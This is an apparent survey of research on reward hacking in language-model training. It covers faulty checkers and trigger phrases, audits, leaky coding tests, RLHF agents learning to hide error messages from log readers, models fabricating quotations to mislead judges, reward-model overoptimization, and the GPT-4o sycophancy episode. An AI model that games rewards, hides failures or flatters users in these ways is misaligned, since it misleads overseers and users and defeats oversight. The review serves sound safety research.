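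To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues calculated each trigger's "conditional advantage", which is the average advantage that an exact checker would have given the outputs containing it. This is positive if those outputs tend to be better than the rest. The researchers then repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases as triggers. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and common phrases with a positive one led to a plateau. Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage mostly died out before they could do harm, because the policy was also being rewarded for correct answers that didn't contain them.

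Another result shows that a checker's initial error rate is a poor guide to accuracy after training. The checker that accepted near misses did so both above and below the true answer. Egashira and colleagues changed it to accept near misses on only one side, either above or below. The new checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but accuracy ended up lower, especially for the larger model. They suggest that accepting errors on only one side pushed the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

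### What makes accepted errors spread

In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) give a mathematical account of when accepted errors become more common relative to correct outputs. They assume that the checker is fixed and accepts every correct output. Let p be the share of the policy's outputs that the checker accepts, and q the share of accepted outputs that are errors. Correct outputs then make up p(1 − q) of everything the policy produces, and accepted errors make up pq. Training pushes p up, but the reward does not depend on q. Correct outputs become rarer, even as the reward rises, whenever q rises enough to outweigh the increase in p.

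Their main formula is for the log-odds of accepted errors, log(q/(1 − q)), which go up and down with q. For each kind of output, there is a direction in which to change the model's parameters that raises the logarithm of its probability fastest. Call these directions C for correct outputs, E for accepted errors and N for rejected outputs, each with a length equal to how fast the logarithm rises. Then

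rate of change of log-odds = p(1 − p) × [(E − C)·(C − N) + q × |E − C|²]

The last term is the hack bias. Accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their share of accepted outputs, so this term is never negative, and it grows as the errors become more common. The other term in the brackets is the correctness-to-hack leakage. It is positive if the changes that favour correct outputs over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct outputs. For example, if most rejected programs crash, learning to avoid crashes might favour carelessly written programs over carefully written ones. Negative leakage counteracts the hack bias and can outweigh it.

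In one simulation, Moya and colleagues varied the leakage by changing only the features of the rejected outputs. In every run, 30% of the accepted outputs were wrong at the start. Correctness rose with the reward throughout training when leakage was strongly negative, but when leakage was positive, correctness improved briefly and then began to fall. The outputs that the checker judges correctly can therefore affect whether its mistakes spread.

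### One prompt and three outcomes

The simplest case has one prompt and three possible outcomes: a correct output, an accepted error and a rejected output. The policy is a softmax, meaning that each outcome has a number, called a logit, and a probability proportional to e raised to that number. Following the gradient of the acceptance rate raises the logit of each accepted outcome at a rate of (1 − p) times the outcome's own probability. The log-odds of accepted errors are the difference between the two logits, so they change at a rate of

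(1 − p) × (pq − p(1 − q)) = p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

In the general formula, the leakage here is −1 and the hack bias is 2q. The errors become more common relative to correct outputs if they make up more than half of what the checker accepts, and less common if they make up less than half. Both outcomes earn the same reward, but the policy produces one more often than the other, so training reinforces that one more often.

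Suppose the policy starts with 12% correct outputs and 10% accepted errors. The acceptance rate is 22%, and the log-odds of errors fall at a rate of about 0.016. If the two percentages are the other way round, the log-odds rise at the same rate. Following the equations forward gives these results:

| Acceptance rate | Starting with 12% correct and 10% accepted errors | Starting with 10% correct and 12% accepted errors |
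|---|---|---|
| 22% | 12% correct, 10% errors | 10% correct, 12% errors |
| 89% | 56% correct, 33% errors | 33% correct, 56% errors |
| 99% | 75% correct, 24% errors | 24% correct, 75% errors |

A difference of two outputs in a hundred at the start grows to fifty. An early check can mislead, because correct outputs in the right-hand column more than triple before they start to decline, which happens only when acceptance is already close to 90%. The reward follows the same curve in both columns. GRPO's division by the standard deviation would change the speed of these changes but not their path, at least with one prompt and large groups.

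### A trick that works on every prompt

With many prompts, a wrong program that passes the tests for one task is usually no use for another. The word "Certainly" worked on every sum. To see what difference this makes, suppose there are M prompts, each starting with 12% correct outputs and 10% accepted errors. Each prompt has its own correct answer with its own logit, but the accepted error is the same trick everywhere, with one logit that all the prompts share. A success with the trick on any prompt makes it more likely on all of them, while a correct answer to one prompt reinforces only that answer. The log-odds of errors on each prompt now change at a rate of

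(1 − p) × (pq − p(1 − q)/M)

With one prompt, this is the earlier formula, and the correct answer gains. With two prompts, the trick gains at a rate of about 0.03, even though it is still less common than the correct answer. With 100 prompts, correct answers that made up 12% of outputs would lose ground to any trick that made up more than 0.12%.

The example exaggerates, because real skills carry over between prompts too. A model that gets better at subtraction gets better at every problem that involves it. But a simple trick that never varies can carry over more easily, because correct work has to fit the prompt.

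Moya and colleagues tested a trick of this kind on a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the checker tested only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint in which those two digits were right and the earlier part was wrong, so copying the hint always passed. The model was first trained on a mixture of 30% correct responses, 30% accepted errors and 40% rejected responses. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of its outputs on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. In the one-prompt model, starting with equal shares of correct responses and accepted errors would have left the odds between them unchanged. It therefore seems to have mattered a great deal that copying worked on every prompt and was presumably easier than following the rules.

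### What the training record cannot reveal

Judged by reward alone, that run would have looked like a success. Moya and colleagues prove that better records would not have been enough to reveal the problem. They assume an observer who sees every prompt, output, verdict and parameter update, and they compare a situation in which every output the checker accepts is correct with one in which some accepted outputs are errors. The prompts, the checker, the starting model and the random numbers are the same in both.

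The policy therefore writes the same first output in both situations, the checker returns the same verdict, and the algorithm makes the same update. Every later step also starts from identical models and has the same result. An automatic monitor that uses only the record must then raise an alarm in both situations or in neither, so it is wrong about one of them. A longer run doesn't help, because it only adds more identical entries.

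Developers can know that some accepted outputs are errors without knowing which ones. For any way of dividing the accepted outputs into correct ones and errors, the opposite division fits the record equally well. An adjustment to training that makes errors rarer under one division makes correct outputs rarer under the other, so no adjustment based only on the record can guarantee fewer errors without a loss of correct outputs. This includes the penalty for drifting from a reference copy, which limits how far errors can spread but doesn't distinguish them from correct outputs.

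The proof assumes that nothing is known in advance about which outputs are correct, which is rarely true. A person who knows what a median is can read a program that only stores three answers and see that it is wrong. That knowledge comes from outside the training record and excludes the case in which the program is correct. The proof therefore doesn't rule out monitors that work well on particular tasks, as long as they use some information about the task beyond the checker's verdicts. If the output is a copied novel, even a careful reading may not provide enough of that information.

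### How audits restore control

An audit is a slower and more reliable check on a sample of accepted outputs. Moya and colleagues use the results to add a correction to each training update. They find the parameter change that would make the audited errors less likely, then remove the part that would affect how fast acceptance grows. Acceptance is the sum of correct outputs and accepted errors, so when this correction reduces accepted errors, correct outputs increase by the same amount. In the digit task, the model reached 97.2% correct when they audited every accepted output and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

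The method has several requirements. The audit has to give the right answer. Each accepted output must have a known chance of an audit that is greater than zero, so that the algorithm can give every error it finds the proper weight. If it audits one output in four, each discovered error counts four times, to stand in for the three that it probably missed. The correction also has to be stronger than the push that errors get from the checker, and it has to stay stronger as the policy changes and makes new kinds of errors. If all of this holds and the audits cover every kind of error that occurs, the accepted-error share at time t is at most

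e^(−λκt) × (initial share) + D/(4λκ) × (1 − e^(−λκt))

Here λ is the strength of the correction, and D is an upper limit on the pressure towards errors during the run. The correction's effectiveness must be at least κ times the accepted-error share throughout the run, where κ is a constant. The initial errors decay exponentially, but if the pressure persists, the bound still allows a remainder of up to D/(4λκ), which shrinks as the correction gets stronger.

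Like Saunders's very large penalties, the weighting works badly when the chance of detection is small. If one output in a thousand is audited, each discovered error counts a thousand times and most batches contain none, so individual updates become very erratic. The theory also doesn't cover audits that have their own blind spots. If a second reader can't find the source of a copied essay either, the audit labels the essay as original, and the correction then preserves the reward for copying.

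Egashira and colleagues tried a simpler method, replacing the faulty checker with the exact one in some training steps. Using the exact checker in one step out of ten turned most of the plateaus into delays. The "python" run still collapsed at that frequency and needed the exact checker in every other step. In most of these runs, the trigger never went away. The model learned to include it and also get the sum right, so the faulty checker accepted every answer and only the exact checker provided a useful training signal. The amount of auditing a developer needs therefore depends on the trick, in particular on whether the model can use it and still do the task.

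### Training on leaky tests

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured how much harm an ordinary checker's mistakes do, which the evidence above does not show. The checker was the set of tests in MBPP, a well-known collection of short Python tasks with about three tests each. An extended version, MBPP+, has about 105 extra tests per task. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on 250 of the tasks, with either the original tests or the extra ones as the reward and everything else the same. Each version ran for 400 steps with five random seeds. Zhang registered in advance that the original tests would count as no worse if the data ruled out a loss of 1.5 percentage points or more on tasks outside the training set.

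The loss was 0.20 points, with an upper confidence limit of 0.75. Reward during training was 8.37 points higher with the original tests, but skill did not measurably differ.

About 15% of the programs that the original tests rewarded failed the extra tests, and this share barely changed during training. Zhang checked all 2,821 of these programs and found that just under half were wrong, or around 7% of all rewarded programs. The others failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests, invalid inputs or time limits. The untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs, which suggests that training preserved existing mistakes rather than teaching the model new ways to exploit the tests. In the largest persistent group of errors, no two of the 55 wrong programs were the same.

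This mostly fits the theory. Accepted errors were a small minority overall, and no single habit produced them across tasks. Variety also weakens them in a softmax model, because each program's logit rises in proportion to its own probability, so the logits of 55 rare programs rise much less than one common program's would. But on the 77 training tasks that Zhang had flagged as leaky, about 46% of rewarded programs failed the extra tests, and on some tasks nearly all of them did. The one-prompt model would predict that errors grow on the worst of these tasks. Zhang found no overall growth in errors in 400 steps, or in a continuation to 800.

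The small loss is less reassuring than it looks, because training improved the models only slightly in either version, by 2.3 to 2.9 points on new MBPP tasks and by less than 2 points on a second set of problems. A loss of 0.75 points, the upper limit, would be roughly a third of the gain. There are also hints of damage on held-out tasks with leaky tests, where theory would expect it. The models trained on the extra tests finished 1.60 points ahead on those tasks. Zhang treats this result as exploratory, because five tasks account for 60% of the difference and it didn't clearly recur in two other model families.

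Zhang took 16 programs per task from the untrained model and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. This count takes little compute, and it predicted which tasks would reward faulty programs during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

### Training against deliberately degraded checkers

The better test suite in MBPP also had faults, whereas *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task whose true score can be computed exactly. A set of rules determines whether an AI agent's action is allowed, based on ten features such as the tool, the user's role and the destination of the data. The model has to explain the decision by citing the features responsible for it. Only 124,416 combinations of features are possible, so a program can work out which features matter in each case. The true score, which goes up to 1, is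 higher when an explanation cites those features and lower when it adds irrelevant ones.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against the exact checker and against seven kinds of degraded checkers. The exact checker scored every output in all the runs, but in the degraded runs its scores had no influence on training. The model started with a true score of 0.731 on rule sets outside the training data. The main results were:

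| Checker used in training | Score according to that checker | True score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.871 | 0.871 (average of two runs) |
| Are the cited features enough to fix the decision? | 0.940 | 0.667 |
| Do the citations include the features that matter? | 0.974 | 0.692 |
| Is the stated decision right? | 1.000 | 0.714 |

The checkers in the second and third rows never deduct points for irrelevant features, and the policy learned to pad its explanations. In one late example, it cited eight features when only three had determined the decision. Like "Certainly", padding works on any prompt. The policy also didn't have to discover padding from scratch, because its early explanations already cited more features than necessary.

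The checker in the last row failed for a different reason. Almost every explanation stated the right decision from the beginning, so the outputs in a group nearly always tied, and 137 of the 150 steps had no training signal. The policy's true score drifted, but the policy wasn't exploiting anything.

Some degraded checkers did little or no harm. One couldn't tell certain related features apart, and another used an AI judge to read the citations. Both usually ranked better explanations above worse ones. Random errors in reading the citations weakened learning but didn't lead to padding.

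Arunkumar and colleagues could largely predict these outcomes before training. They wrote explanations of known quality and measured how often each checker rated the worse of two higher, counting a tie as half. This error rate was 50% for the checker that looked only at the decision, 21% for the one that checked whether the cited features were enough, and 3% for the one that confused related features. A checker that misread 30% of the citations at random had an error rate of 31%, higher than that of the checker that led to padding. The error rate alone therefore predicts the outcome poorly, as Egashira and colleagues also found. Predicting it also requires knowing whether the checker tends to overrate explanations and doing a short trial run to see how soon its rewards start to tie.

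In all ten replication runs, which used different models and settings, the policy trained with the checker that ignored padding ended with a lower true score than the policy trained with exact rewards. The difference exceeded two standard errors in seven of the runs. The size of the loss varied across settings, and attempts to find a formula for it gave no stable result.

This kind of advance test needs a trustworthy standard to compare the checker with. One of the degraded checkers used an outdated copy of the rules that was missing a single rule. Omitting the most important rule changed the decision in 10% of all possible cases. A developer who had only the outdated copy would have found no disagreement to investigate.

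## Human judges and the reward models trained on them

People who judge AI systems usually see only part of what the systems did. For example, someone rating a chatbot's answer doesn't see the web pages it drew on, and someone reading an agent's log doesn't see what the agent left out. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what RLHF does in this situation.

In their model, the agent's work has a true value, but the person sees only an observation of it, such as a log. The person estimates the value by averaging over everything that could have produced the log, weighted by how probable each possibility is. When comparing two logs, the person is more likely to prefer the first the further its estimate exceeds the second's. This is generous to human judges, since real people also make mistakes in reasoning. Standard RLHF assumes that the person saw everything,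 so even with unlimited comparisons it learns how good the work looks to the person rather than its true value.

### A log with a missing error

In the main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a package for running computations on graphics cards. The agent can add a short instruction to its command that discards any error messages. The person reads only the log. If it mentions the drivers and says nothing about CUDA, either the agent never tried to install CUDA or it failed and hid the failure. Suppose the person thinks these are equally likely:

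| What happened after the drivers were installed | What the log shows | True value | Person's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | Both successes | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error shown | Drivers and an error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | Drivers only | −5 | −2 |
| CUDA not attempted | Drivers only | 1 | −2 |

If the installation works half the time, attempting it with normal logging is worth 3.5 on average, and it looks that way to the person. Attempting it with errors hidden is worth only 3.0, because the person dislikes hidden failures, but it looks worth 4.5. RLHF therefore trains the agent to hide its errors. Normal logging would look better only if the person were more than five-sixths sure that a log without CUDA conceals a failure.

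Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A policy shows it if the policy looks better to the person than the best policy would, and if the person overestimates its work by more than they would overestimate the best policy's. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive, but the inflation depends on the person not knowing the policy. Someone who knew that this agent always tried to install CUDA would recognize every log without CUDA as a hidden failure, so hiding failures would no longer increase the agent's reward.

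Greater suspicion can cause a different failure. Suppose the CUDA installation works only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the drivers, for a value of 1. If the person is 90% sure that a log without CUDA conceals a failure, stopping looks to them as if it's worth −4.4. Trying to install CUDA with normal logging is worth −2.5, both in fact and in the person's estimate, so RLHF trains the agent to make an attempt that will probably fail, because the attempt shows that it isn't hiding anything. This is called overjustification, in which a policy reduces the person's underestimates but achieves less true value. In a second example, an agent can print a long log to prove that it installed a package. If the person is distrustful, the agent prints the log, which they don't want to read, but if they trust silence too much, it skips the installation.

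At least one of the two failures must occur whenever RLHF prefers a policy that is worse than the best one, provided that the same events always produce the same observation. The reason is a short piece of arithmetic:

apparent value = true value + average overestimate − average underestimate

The learned policy has a higher apparent value but a lower true value than the best policy. It must therefore have larger overestimates, called deceptive inflation, or smaller underestimates, called overjustification.

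A developer who knew what the person could see, and what they would infer from it, could try to correct for the person's limited view. This correction found the best policy in three of four tests with simulated people whose beliefs were known exactly. The exception was the case in the table above where the agent hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no number of comparisons can determine how much the person values each of these outcomes. With real people, the developer would also have to guess their beliefs.

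### An experiment with time-limited judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes a model's mistakes harder for real people to catch. The study used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. The judges were 35 experienced readers, who had the passage and three minutes per answer. In the programming task, another 7-billion-parameter model wrote solutions to competition problems. Ten students with Python experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each and the option to run their own tests.

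For the reading task, the researchers trained one version of the model against a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another against a general reward model based on chatbot users' preferences. There weren't enough human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. In a pilot study, people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, and the two-test reward agreed with people's verdicts almost as well as people agreed with one another.

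Correctness hardly changed in any of the three settings, but people approved the outputs more often:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Share of verdicts that were wrong | Share of wrong outputs that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, imitated verdicts | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
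| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the first row, people ended up doing worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model's training, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they weren't putting in less effort.

The trained reading model invented statistics and quotations that people found convincing, whereas the untrained model's inventions were sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. The trained programming model wrote code with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. People found this code hard to read and relied on their own tests. Some wrong programs passed all of those tests, even though the tests had never been part of training. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and people were misled much less. This suggests that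 the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### The passages that the models never received

The main challenge to the experiment came from Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, who had planned to build on it. Their paper, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026), reports that the reward models in the reading task never received the passage. They scored each argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself, so they could reward plausibility but had little basis for rewarding correctness. The code also cut the passages so short that, according to GPT-4o, between 86% and 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from what remained. In the researchers' rerun, the trained model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

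Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model and a newer language model, which they let reason before answering. They gave both models the full passages, and accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but withheld the text again, as in the original experiment, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They count the lack of a decline as the end of reward hacking, but this test is narrow because a model that stays near chance could still become more convincing.

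The original researchers replied that they had limited the information deliberately, since real judges can't check long texts either. An appendix to the original paper lists the reward model's inputs, which don't include the passage, but the paper presents its training as standard practice and doesn't discuss the omission. Most developers would try to avoid leaving the passage out.

The criticism greatly weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces misleading models, but it weakens the human measurements less. The judges had the passage, and they were still misled by arguments trained to satisfy a reward model that wasn't given it. The critics didn't repeat the human study, and they reran only one of the three settings. In the programming task, they found that about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut and that programs were limited to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense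 code. They doubted that this explained most of the effect.

The experiment is therefore best read as an extreme case of what Lang and colleagues describe. The reward depended on a check that lacked the decisive information. The policy lacked that information too, so it couldn't easily earn the reward by being right. With the full text, being right was the easier way to earn reward.

Separate evidence indicates that satisfaction with a model's responses can rise while their honesty falls. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF, the share of a chat model's responses with the top satisfaction rating rose by 48% to more than 80%. In a marketplace benchmark, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

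### Training too hard against a reward model

A reward model introduces errors of its own, because it only predicts what people would say. The standard measurements of their effect come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which used models of the GPT-3 generation. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so the paper used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained smaller reward models on its preferences, optimized outputs against those smaller models, and tracked the large model's score, which they treated as the true score.

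They measured how far a policy had moved from its starting point by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. This is the average, over the trained policy's outputs, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each output has become. The distance d is the square root of the KL. They found

true score with reinforcement learning = d × (α − β log d)

true score with best-of-n = d × (α − βd)

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. Best-of-n involves no training of the policy. It generates n responses and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. In both formulas the true score rises at first, as α dominates, and later falls. For best-of-n it peaks at d = α/2β, and at twice that distance it is back where it started. The researchers fitted this curve to results for up to 1,000 responses, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

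Random noise alone doesn't explain the fall in the true score. Suppose the reward model's score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting outputs with high scores then selects partly for noise. If the true scores and the noise vary equally, only half of any gain in the reward model's score is real, but outputs with higher scores are still better on average. For the true score to fall, the errors must follow a different pattern, such as being largest on unusual outputs that optimization makes common. Egashira and colleagues found a similar contrast between random errors and repeatable ones.

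Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely helped. A larger policy reached its peak at almost the same distance as a smaller one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, so the problem persists without a separate reward model.

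### How far the policy may move

The usual safeguard is the penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard objective, which is to maximize

average reward − β × KL from the reference policy

where β now sets the size of the penalty. In the 2022 experiments, this penalty had much the same effect as stopping the training early. It didn't improve the true score at any given distance.

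Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a policy should move when its reward model has learned from M comparisons. They treat the possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the policy may move by a KL of at most K, its true gain is at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the chance that a given response is suitable for the current prompt. The two limits have similar explanations. The best of N normal draws is typically about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean, and a KL of K is roughly what it takes to pick the best of e^K responses. M comparisons, on the other hand, involve at most 2M different responses, and the data contain no information about any others. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further can't raise this ceiling, and it risks exploiting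 errors in the reward model. The permitted KL should therefore grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Raising the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 increases √(log M) by only about 40%.

The researchers tested the formula over that range, using a 70-billion-parameter model in place of human judges. For their smallest reward model, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best true score, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. Log M explained almost as much, at 99.0%, though the advantage of √(log M) was clearer with larger reward models. They used best-of-n and reweighted sampled responses, but haven't yet tested the formula with human judgements or by training a policy.

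The result applies to errors caused by too little data. Its theory assumes that each comparison is more likely than not to favour the truly better response. The person reading the installation log breaks that assumption because they consistently prefer a hidden error to a visible one, and more comparisons from the same log would teach the reward model the same preference.

### Averaging several reward models

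Developers can also train several reward models and average their scores, so that an output has to satisfy more than one. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much this can help. If each of m reward models has errors with variance σ², and the errors have an average correlation of ρ, then

variance of the average error = σ² × (1/m + (1 − 1/m) × ρ)

Averaging five reward models whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 reduces the variance of the error by 40%. Adding more models can never reduce it by more than half in total, because the models share the remaining error. Reviewing earlier experiments, Afrin and Shihab note that ensembles often reduce over-optimization, especially when their members differ before they learn human preferences, but that outputs can still exploit mistakes the members share.

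Disagreement among reward models can't reveal mistakes they all share. If every model overrates flattery by 0.3 points, their scores are the same as if flattery made a response 0.3 points better. Telling these cases apart requires information from outside the ensemble. A single stronger judge may not be enough, because its own random errors look like an error shared by all the reward models. The researchers suggest comparing the ensemble with two outside measures whose errors are unrelated, such as an exact check and a separate judge.

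### The GPT-4o update that users liked

The best-documented case in a deployed product is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

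The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, and *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which such a bias in preference data carries over to the reward and then to the model's behaviour. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't isolate the effect of the ratings, so they may be only part of the cause.

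OpenAI's checks before release didn't catch the problem. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published guidelines for its models included avoiding it, as former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler pointed out to Fortune (2025). Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released it.

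The user trial was a poor test of this reward because both relied on the same kind of judgement. Someone who has just read a flattering answer knows whether they enjoyed it, but not whether a decision based on it will turn out badly. If training produces answers that users enjoy but that lead to bad decisions, those answers will look like an improvement in the trial. The testers instead judged whether the model behaved as OpenAI intended. OpenAI has since said that it will test for sycophancy and let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

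The case also supports Chandna and colleagues' distinction between ratings from users and ratings from paid annotators. They accept that training on user feedback has led to misleading behaviour in real products, but think there is less evidence about annotators, who usually have instructions and no personal stake in the answer.

### Judges facing a persuasive AI

A policy that earns reward by convincing people can do more damage the better it is at convincing them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford reported experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They found that AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters, even when the experts chose their topics, prepared in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. AI was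 also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations to Save the Children.

For human judges, this means that an AI's ability to win an argument is poor evidence that it is right. Judges also can't count on models being too clumsy to persuade them. But the study measured persuasion, and people can be persuaded of things that are true. Its participants weren't inspecting work for errors, and the researchers didn't train the systems on the participants' verdicts. The study therefore doesn't estimate how often a careful judge would accept a wrong program or a false answer.

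The AI's advantage in the study seemed to come from supplying more information, faster. After coaching, human experts could match an AI that was limited to human writing speed and message length. A judge with three minutes to assess a long argument will struggle to check its claims, so shorter arguments and more time might help, as might AI critics that point out possible flaws. None of these would have helped the person reading the installation log unless it also revealed the missing error.

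## Software tests and answer matching as the check

An automatic check gives the same result however persuasive an output is, and it stays consistent over millions of outputs. But its builder must decide what counts as success before seeing the outputs. For software, developers mostly build these checks from work that programmers have already done, rather than writing them by hand.

### From a bug fix to a reward

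The Qwen Team's pipeline in *The Verification Horizon* starts from pull requests (proposed changes to software projects on the code-hosting site GitHub) that respond to an issue, a written report of a bug or missing feature. The pipeline splits each accepted change into the fix and the tests that came with it, then restores the project to its state before the change. The AI agent gets an instruction based on the issue, edits the old code, and earns the reward if its version passes the tests.

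Before accepting a task, the pipeline runs the tests twice. They must fail on the old code and pass with the programmer's fix. If they don't, an AI agent repairs the testing script and tries again. This screens out tests that can't run and tests that pass whatever the code does. But it checks the tests on only two programs, the old code and the fixed code, and the policy will write many others.

Suppose an issue reports that a function for averaging a list crashes when the list is empty. The programmer makes the function return 0 for an empty list and adds a test for this. The test fails before the fix and passes afterwards, so the task qualifies. If no older test covers ordinary lists, a program that returns 0 for every list also passes, which is an accepted error. A program that returns "no value" for an empty list fails, and this is a false negative because the issue never stated what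 the function should return.

Mismatches like this are common because people write issues for colleagues who already know the project. They may settle the details in another conversation or rely on the project's customs. The Qwen Team found instructions that were only a few words long or referred to private Slack discussions, and tests of something unrelated to the request. Some tests required the agent's code to reproduce a typo.

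To find such tasks, the team built an AI judge that can open the project's files, run commands and read the tests. The judge decides whether the instruction is clear and whether the tests match it. The version that was best at judging the match had examples to learn from and could consult the programmer's fix. Measured against human labels, its precision was 76% and its recall was 87%. This apparently means that it recognized 87% of the well-matched tasks, but that about a quarter of the tasks it approved were ones people had labelled as mismatched. Its precision was higher on clarity, at 100%, with a recall of 83%.

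Low-quality tasks were much more common among the tasks a model never solved than among those it usually solved. A developer who takes a low pass rate as a sign of difficulty will therefore keep many broken tasks. When the Qwen Team trained a model only on tasks the judge had approved, the model's scores rose on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro and stayed about the same on SWE-bench Verified. All three benchmarks are made from real issues and tests, so they can have the same faults as the training tasks.

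### Patches that pass the tests but fail review

Having a project's maintainers review outputs that passed the tests is one way to estimate how many are unacceptable. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three well-known Python projects review 296 AI-written patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

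Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR divided the models' approval rates by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches approved would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' adjusted approval rates were on average 24 percentage points lower than their test scores, or 35 points lower without the adjustment.

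The maintainers rejected some patches for not solving the problem or for breaking other code, and those patches are accepted errors by any standard. They rejected others for poor code quality, such as ignoring the project's conventions, and those count as accepted errors only if the developer wanted code that a project could adopt. The maintainers accepted Claude 4 Opus's patches little more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but a larger share of Opus's failures were purely matters of quality.

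METR also estimated the task length, in human working time, at which each model succeeds half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the estimate was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. These estimates are rough because most SWE-bench tasks are short.

The models had one attempt each, while a human contributor usually gets comments and revises the patch, so the study doesn't show that the models were unable to write acceptable code. Newer models may also do better. An earlier study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 larger tasks from two projects. The model passed the tests on 38% of them, but none of the 15 patches that METR staff reviewed was ready to merge.

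Maintainers make mistakes too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines coding agents' fixes for slow software. Nine of the 30 fixes that maintainers had merged brought no significant improvement on the main workload or made it slower, and nearly half changed the program's behaviour on inputs their tests didn't cover. In most cases the tests that came with the fix also passed on the old code, so those tests would have failed the first requirement of the Qwen pipeline. A maintainer's approval is better evidence than a passed test, but it would still be a noisy reward.

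### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to provide reliable tests, having experts screen 1,699 tasks and keeping 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports serious flaws in 59.4% of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of these tasks.

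In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that the instruction never mentioned. One set of tests imported a function called "get_annotation", so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the instruction didn't ask for. For example, a programmer had fixed three problems in a mathematics library with one change, and the tests covered all three, but the instruction described only one.

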